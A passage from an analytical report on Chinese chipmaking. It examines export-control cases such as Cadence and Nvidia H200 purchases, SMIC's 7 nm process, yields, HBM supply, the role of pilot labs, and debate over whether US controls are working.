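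Some of the technology then went to Phytium, a Chinese company that designs processors for the same family of supercomputers. In October 2020 Cadence let the supposed CAD centre transfer its contracts to Phytium. Cadence had checked that Phytium was legally separate from NUDT, but it knew by then that earlier exports under the CAD centre's name had gone to NUDT illegally. It supplied Phytium with software and circuit designs until February 2021, two months before BIS blacklisted the company.

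In November 2021 BIS privately warned Cadence that the CAD centre might be a front for NUDT, but it didn't add the name to the Entity List until June 2022. For nearly eight months, other suppliers checking only the list would have seen no warning. Cadence had to pay more than $140 million in total after the two agencies credited each other's fines.

The Cadence case is the best-documented example of a Chinese university helping a chip company get American design technology. It is limited evidence about manufacturing, because Phytium designs chips but owns no factory, and none of the 56 exports was a machine for making chips. University staff could download the software without a visit from Cadence, whereas a lithography scanner arrives in many crates and has to be installed by its maker's engineers. A university that passed a scanner to SMIC would need far more people to keep the transfer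 secret.

### Two Nvidia chips for a management school

The most recent case involves Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research related to military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. On 21 October 2026 it published the result of a tender for two Nvidia H200 chips, which are among Nvidia's most capable for training AI systems. The university's management school had chosen a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, at a price of 874,700 yuan (about $123,000).

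The Reuters report by Baptista (2026), *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, describes a completed purchase, which a tender result doesn't prove. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the record confirms neither delivery nor where the chips came from. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order, so delivery is likely, but a supplier can pass the check and still fail to deliver. Since January 2026 the US has considered some H200 sales to China case by case, but only if no blacklisted organisation is involved or gets remote access.

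Renting chips may matter more than buying them. In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month rental contracts, each for a server with eight H200 chips. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, almost exactly the price of one H200 in the October tender. If the servers ran continuously, the school would pay about 11 yuan per chip per hour. Another procurement record lists a similar Nvidia chip, the H800, at 10 yuan an hour for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The similar prices suggest an ordinary rental market in which blacklisted universities pay no large premium.

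Baptista's 26 procurement and corporate records show several other universities buying from Chinese resellers for their own use. Blacklisted chip firms seek a different kind of help from labs. A chipmaker that wanted a few H200s could approach the same resellers without a university's help. H200s can run simulations but can't etch or inspect a wafer, so their availability is weak evidence of access to chipmaking machines.

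### Is stricter research security worth the cost?

Several US lists name Chinese universities, with different effects. Suppliers to a buyer on the Unverified List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement before shipping even goods that need no licence (law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports restricted to 13 entities added to unverified list*). BIS added well-known Chinese universities such as Renmin and Tongji in April 2019 (ChinaFile, *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation*, 2019), but by April 2025 only one Chinese university, Sun Yat-sen, and one institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences remained on the list (BIS, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744—Unverified List*, 2025).

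The Pentagon has since increased pressure through a different list, kept under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, which covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. In July 2026 it added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the latter of which runs the CHIPX photonics line. The listing bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that involves either university, but it doesn't stop foreign toolmakers from selling to them. In August the Pentagon gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their ties with listed institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026).

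The Pentagon argues that these institutions increase the risk of someone misappropriating research funded by American taxpayers. Some evidence supports this concern. Kharon reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked on hypersonic weapons while it had research ties with American universities and companies. A visiting researcher can also take home unpublished know-how that a company would need a licence to send to a blacklisted firm.

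Philip Altbach, a higher education specialist at Boston College, would rather keep research ties and verify them. He says their erosion damages both countries. Judging by publication figures, the United States has a lot to lose. In 2024, 53 per cent of US semiconductor papers had a foreign co-author, three times the Chinese share, and China was the most frequent partner. US output in the field also fell by 31 per cent between 2018 and 2023.

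A rule can make universities and researchers cautious well beyond the projects it covers. The University of Illinois has told its researchers to use "extreme caution" even with informal collaborations. A study described in Scientific American found that while the US National Institutes of Health was investigating foreign interference, American scientists with collaborators in China became less productive than those with partners elsewhere. Beijing added to the problem in 2023 by widening its definition of spying.

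The case for restrictions is strongest where a project would give a military university instruments or unpublished process know-how. It's much weaker for research that both sides intend to publish, because Chinese firms can read the results whether or not an American helped write them. A ban on joint research also wouldn't have prevented the Cadence exports, which went ahead even though NUDT was already on the Entity List and Cadence's export officer had warned the staff.

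## How far pilot lines can close the gap

Chinese chipmakers trail the leaders in transistor size (the node), yield, cost and volume, and they depend more on foreign machines. Universities and pilot lines can help much more with some of these problems than with others, so even if a lab succeeds at everything it tries, most of the gap could remain.

### Node

SMIC's best process in volume production is N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm technology. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030 phone processor and its latest Ascend AI chips. SMIC has said so little about N+3 that the industry spent months guessing whether the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of the previous generation. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question with measurements of the chip.

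In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) calculate that SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, a process TSMC introduced around 2020. The research institute Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin AI chips, at about 224 million, so SMIC has roughly half the density of the leaders.

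The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with every 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. This comparison makes SMIC look more advanced than it is, because these are only the short wires inside each cell of the circuit. SMIC also appears to need two rounds of side-wall patterning to make them, while N6 needs only one for its equivalent layer.

Performance also depends on more than density. Apple's low-power phone core is 20 per cent faster in integer calculations than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and draws 1 watt rather than 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work for the same energy. Part of this gap comes from Apple's better core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

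SMIC still has room to improve without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. They expect the step to N+4 to be harder than the step to N+3, since at least one more wiring layer would need a second round of patterning. TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects its density lead to stay at about two to one until 2030.

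Huawei hopes to get round this by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It says its first stacked phone processor has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 per cent less power. But Huawei counts both layers against the area of one, so the density figure doesn't mean that SMIC is printing smaller transistors. A teardown reported in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) found that the lower layer is mostly cache memory and input and output circuits. Huawei can evidently bond two layers in a commercial phone chip, but it has yet to show that it can divide much of a processor's logic between them.

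### Yield and cost

SMIC doesn't publish N+3's yield, so the evidence is indirect. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC uses repeated DUV patterning to make the node's fine wires.

Huawei's own designs are a better clue. Its 2025 AI processor, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of them. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to get more working chips from each wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes smaller pieces, joined by advanced packaging, as the way for Chinese AI chips to reach reasonable yields.

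Prices are less informative, because the Ascend has no authoritative price and subsidies to the buyer or seller could make an expensive chip look cheap. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, while both chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

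### Volume

On 25 February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aimed to make 100,000 within one to two years. One of its sources said China also aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) repeated the figures the same day.

The article, as the Chinese outlet 36Kr republished it, gives no period for the figures. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* and Asia Business Daily's *China Seeks to Expand Advanced Chip Production Fivefold* both treat them as monthly. They must be monthly, because at a 70 per cent yield, 20,000 wafers a year would produce only about six million phone processors, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

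Other estimates of current capacity are higher:

| Source | What it counts | 2025 or early 2026, wafers a month | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia's sources | Output of "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000 | Target of 100,000 by 2027 or early 2028, then 500,000 more by 2030 |
| Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
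| UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware | "Advanced" fabs, apparently 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |

Estimates differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not be able to set up production lines with them in 2026 because it lacked supporting equipment. An estimate based on delivered scanners would count those lines even if they produced no finished wafers.

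The 2030 target looks very hard to reach. If each advanced wafer needs 40 exposures on the best DUV scanners and each scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month, the first 80,000 extra wafers a month would take 32 more scanners, and the next 500,000 would take 200. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 45 DUV machines of all kinds a year between 2021 and 2024. China's own immersion machines are still being tested.

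Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

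### Memory for AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei more than its processors do. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and its technology is about two generations behind. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to go into only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which suits only some AI work. The remaining half a million depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

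That stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Nvidia's supply of usable HBM would then be 11 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips would meanwhile get much more computing out of each gigabyte, so with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

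CXMT's regular memory is advancing faster. The company announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). But to turn DRAM into HBM, a supplier has to drill connections through the chips and stack them, and one bad chip can spoil a stack.

### Dependence on foreign machines

SMIC makes its most advanced chips mostly on foreign equipment. 3DTested says SMIC developed its N+3 process with machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones. That date is probably too early, since SMIC kept buying machines from the Netherlands and Japan through 2023. Chinese machines made up only about 23 per cent of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending in 2025, and the share is much lower in lithography.

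Machines for bonding stacked chips are easier to get. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't specifically cover most of the equipment for stacking two layers, including wafer bonders from the Austrian company EV Group. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The controls more tightly restrict the machines that line and fill the vertical connections with metal, which matter more as the number of layers grows. China is therefore less exposed to the controls in packaging than in printing transistors, but for now it still buys foreign packaging machines too.

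### The case for the labs

Anyone who thinks pilot lines can close much of this gap has to accept five premises:

1. The labs can still get things that blacklisted firms can't.
2. Testing at a lab shortens development.
3. The results carry over to volume production.
4. That production is large and good enough to matter.
5. China would have progressed more slowly without the labs.

The first four depend on one another. For example, a lab's excellent foreign machines do little for SMIC if the lab's recipe fails in SMIC's factory. The fifth separates what the labs contributed from what would have happened without them.

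### Access is weakest where the gap is widest

The evidence for the first premise is reasonable. Unlisted labs can lawfully buy many ordinary parts and older machines that a blacklisted firm can't, and Nikkei Asia's unnamed sources say firms use the labs partly for that reason. For example, Epoch AI lists the American company KLA as a supplier of uncontrolled machines for checking how well two bonded chips line up. KLA would still need a licence to sell one to Huawei, but might not need one to sell it to an unlisted packaging lab.

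BIS has listed several of the labs closest to advanced logic chips and lithography, including the Institute of Microelectronics, Zhangjiang Laboratory and the Northern centre in Beijing. The labs that Nikkei Asia named and BIS hasn't listed work mainly on packaging, photonics, power chips and possibly flash memory, so their easier access does little to help firms make 7 nm processors.

Blacklisted firms can still get some advanced equipment. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that ASML could ship a DUV scanner capable of 7 nm production to some of SMIC's sites. They also noted that BIS had not blacklisted CXMT, the company at the centre of the HBM shortage. CXMT could therefore order equipment in its own name and had less need for a lab to buy it.

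Labs can also do little about SMIC's idle machines. If one of SMIC's production lines lacks an inspection machine, a lab that owns one can measure a few wafers but not tens of thousands a month, and SMIC would have to send each wafer out of the factory in the middle of processing.

### How much time a lab saves

A lab can plausibly save a small toolmaker years, because the toolmaker may otherwise have no access to a working production line. The saving is less clear for a chipmaker with its own factory. Short partial recipes speed up experiments, for example, but SMIC can run them in its own factory in Shanghai.

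Nobody has published a comparison of similar projects with and without a lab, so SMIC's record is only a rough guide to whether labs speed up development. SMIC was selling first-generation 7 nm chips by July 2022, and the second generation appeared in August 2023 and the third in late 2025. The gap between generations grew from about one year to more than two, even as the labs expanded. The labs may still have helped, since each generation is harder than the last, but they haven't visibly sped up logic chip development.

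In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT AI chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Epoch AI expects that generation to use SMIC's N+3 process, like the current one, so the earlier date doesn't suggest that SMIC is developing its process technology faster.

### From a lab's recipe to a second factory

Chinese chipmakers can move a process between sites. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing, at the government's direction, its two latest 7 nm processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. If Hua Hong succeeds, American pressure on SMIC alone will be less effective.

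But this is easier than moving a recipe out of a lab, because SMIC has run these processes on large numbers of wafers and knows how they fail. Even so, in August James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class contract chipmaker. A pilot line has much less production experience to pass on, and often has different machines from the factory receiving the recipe.

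Huawei's plan for LogicFolding also suggests how long it takes to move a new process into volume production. Huawei started with a phone chip in 2026 and doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. Phone processors are small and draw perhaps 10 watts, against hundreds for an AI chip, so they are easier to stack and cool. Huawei also needs tens of millions of them, which gives its engineers many chances to improve the bonding process. A lab can help develop the first version of such a process, but Huawei evidently expects to learn much of the rest from several generations of commercial production.

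### Why a few working chips say little about cost

For large AI processors, small differences in the number of defects have an enormous effect on cost. If defects fall at random, the yield follows the formula used for packaging earlier:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the share of chips that work, A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. About 90 chips of 6 cm² fit on a 12-inch wafer. The table uses an assumed processing cost of $10,000 per wafer. All of its figures are illustrative, not measurements of SMIC.

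| D, defects per cm² | Yield | Good chips per wafer | Wafer cost per good chip | Wafers a month for a million good chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 49 | $200 | 1,700 |
| 0.26 | 21% | 19 | $530 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4 or 5 | $2,200 | 18,600 |

The middle row uses an example from Epoch AI, which assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Phone chips would be profitable at this rate, but nearly four in five of the large chips would fail. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, making a million large chips a year would take almost all the advanced wafers that Nikkei Asia's sources think China makes.

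At the worst defect rate in the table, a pilot line running a batch of 25 wafers would still produce about 110 working chips. That's enough to show at a conference, send to customers and test for months, and no one could tell from the chips themselves that each one cost 11 times as much as it would on a good line.

Small samples also give poor estimates of yield. If 9 of the 180 chips on two wafers work, the measured yield is 5 per cent, but the true yield could easily be from about 2 to 10 per cent. Each working chip costs five times as much at a 2 per cent yield as at 10 per cent.

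The formula is too pessimistic for real processors because defects tend to cluster, which ruins fewer chips than if they were spread evenly, and because designers can switch off a faulty section of a chip and sell the rest. Large chips are still at a disadvantage on a line with many defects.

### Is production large enough?

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). These results are weak evidence about N+3, because the AI-related products SMIC singled out were power, memory and controller chips, most of which don't need an advanced process.

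Analysts disagree about what limits Chinese AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to SMIC's limited advanced capacity, while Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI blame high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By rough arithmetic, both could be right. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 3,500 wafers a month. Thirty million phone processors would take about 7,800 more. Huawei could get that many wafers even if total output is below 20,000 a month, so memory would be its tighter limit, while its smaller rivals would have to share the remaining wafers.

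The government decides who gets the scarce wafers. Nikkei Asia's sources say Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm and others. Even Huawei can't make enough to meet demand, which it admitted at its September conference, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

A lab could make the biggest difference by reducing defects. If research at a pilot line let SMIC start N+4 a year early, with the same number of chips and about 20 per cent more transistors on each, Huawei's output would rise from a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to a little under 5. Halving the defects on a 6 cm² chip from 0.5 to 0.25 per square centimetre would instead multiply the number of good chips by about 4.5, though Huawei would need enough memory to go with them. But engineers reduce defects mainly by studying large numbers of wafers on the line that will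 make the product, so a small shared line is less suited to this than to any other part of development.

### What else could explain China's progress

China has advanced in chipmaking since 2022, and supporters of the labs can cite that progress as evidence, but several larger causes were at work in the same years.

Foreign equipment is the most obvious factor. Huawei and its affiliated fabs spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese firms could usually see new controls coming and order years' worth of machines in advance. Much of this buying was legal, including purchases from Japan and the Netherlands before those countries tightened their controls.

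Huawei also used chips that China didn't make. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC produced for Ascend processors and that reached Huawei in violation of the controls. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole*, from 2024, called the diverted wafers relatively few compared with SMIC's output, but a year later the firm thought Huawei would have made far fewer Ascends without them. Counting Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025 as evidence of Chinese manufacturing would therefore overrate SMIC.

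Chinese firms had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the time the US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung alone shipped seven million of the stacks in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

Part of the progress also came from experienced people. Patel and colleagues say CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that American and Japanese equipment makers taught it parts of the process. The state paid for much of the expansion, including $2 billion that the third phase of the national chip fund put into CXMT.

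Some of these explanations are compatible with help from the labs. The state paid to build many of the labs, and an engineer hired from TSMC may well have used one. But the largest known inputs to Chinese AI chips are foreign machines, silicon and memory that companies bought directly or through intermediaries. The improvements in N+3 come largely from tighter patterning and cleverer cell layouts, which SMIC could have developed on its own lines. A lab could have contributed, since teardowns can't show where engineers first tried an idea, but nothing about N+3 requires a lab's help.

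Universities and labs may help more by doing work that no foreign supplier will do for a blacklisted firm. Peking University researchers have announced a prototype of design software for LogicFolding, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei needs the software because ordinary design tools don't lay out one circuit across two layers. If the prototype becomes reliable, it could contribute more to Huawei's chips than a borrowed measuring machine.

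### Are the controls holding China back?

Some analysts think the controls mainly speed up the replacement of foreign suppliers. Chinese chip designers used to send their work to TSMC or Samsung, but an executive at one designer told Nikkei Asia that all of them had now turned to domestic manufacturers. James argues that the sanctions have given SMIC a captive AI market. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it told customers to expect higher prices. Captive customers bring SMIC orders and revenue that it would otherwise have had to win from TSMC. Observers quoted in the state-run Global Times call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls.

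The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues the opposite, that Huawei is falling further behind because it hasn't overcome the controls. It says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure for 2027, but both calculations rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's announced plans, so neither independently confirms the other. Huawei has since set more ambitious targets. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for these and still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

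CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes earlier failures of the controls to how the US applied them. It argues that they can still work if Washington stops large-scale chip smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are often based on different measures. Chinese suppliers can win most of their home market while producing a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The controls probably gave SMIC customers and also kept it from serving them all. The evidence that they limited what SMIC could make is stronger, since it rests on measured transistor densities and on output estimates that show a gap too large to be explained by ordinary errors. It's harder to know how fast Chinese firms would have replaced foreign suppliers without the controls, since Beijing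 was already paying them to try.

Forecasts by supporters of tighter controls have a mixed record. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI now expects it to be enough for 240,000 newer Ascends, which is close. Patel and colleagues also thought that Huawei couldn't make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. But Huawei designed a chip around slower memory and planned to ship 750,000 units. Adding the 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM would bring the total to 990,000, just under a million.
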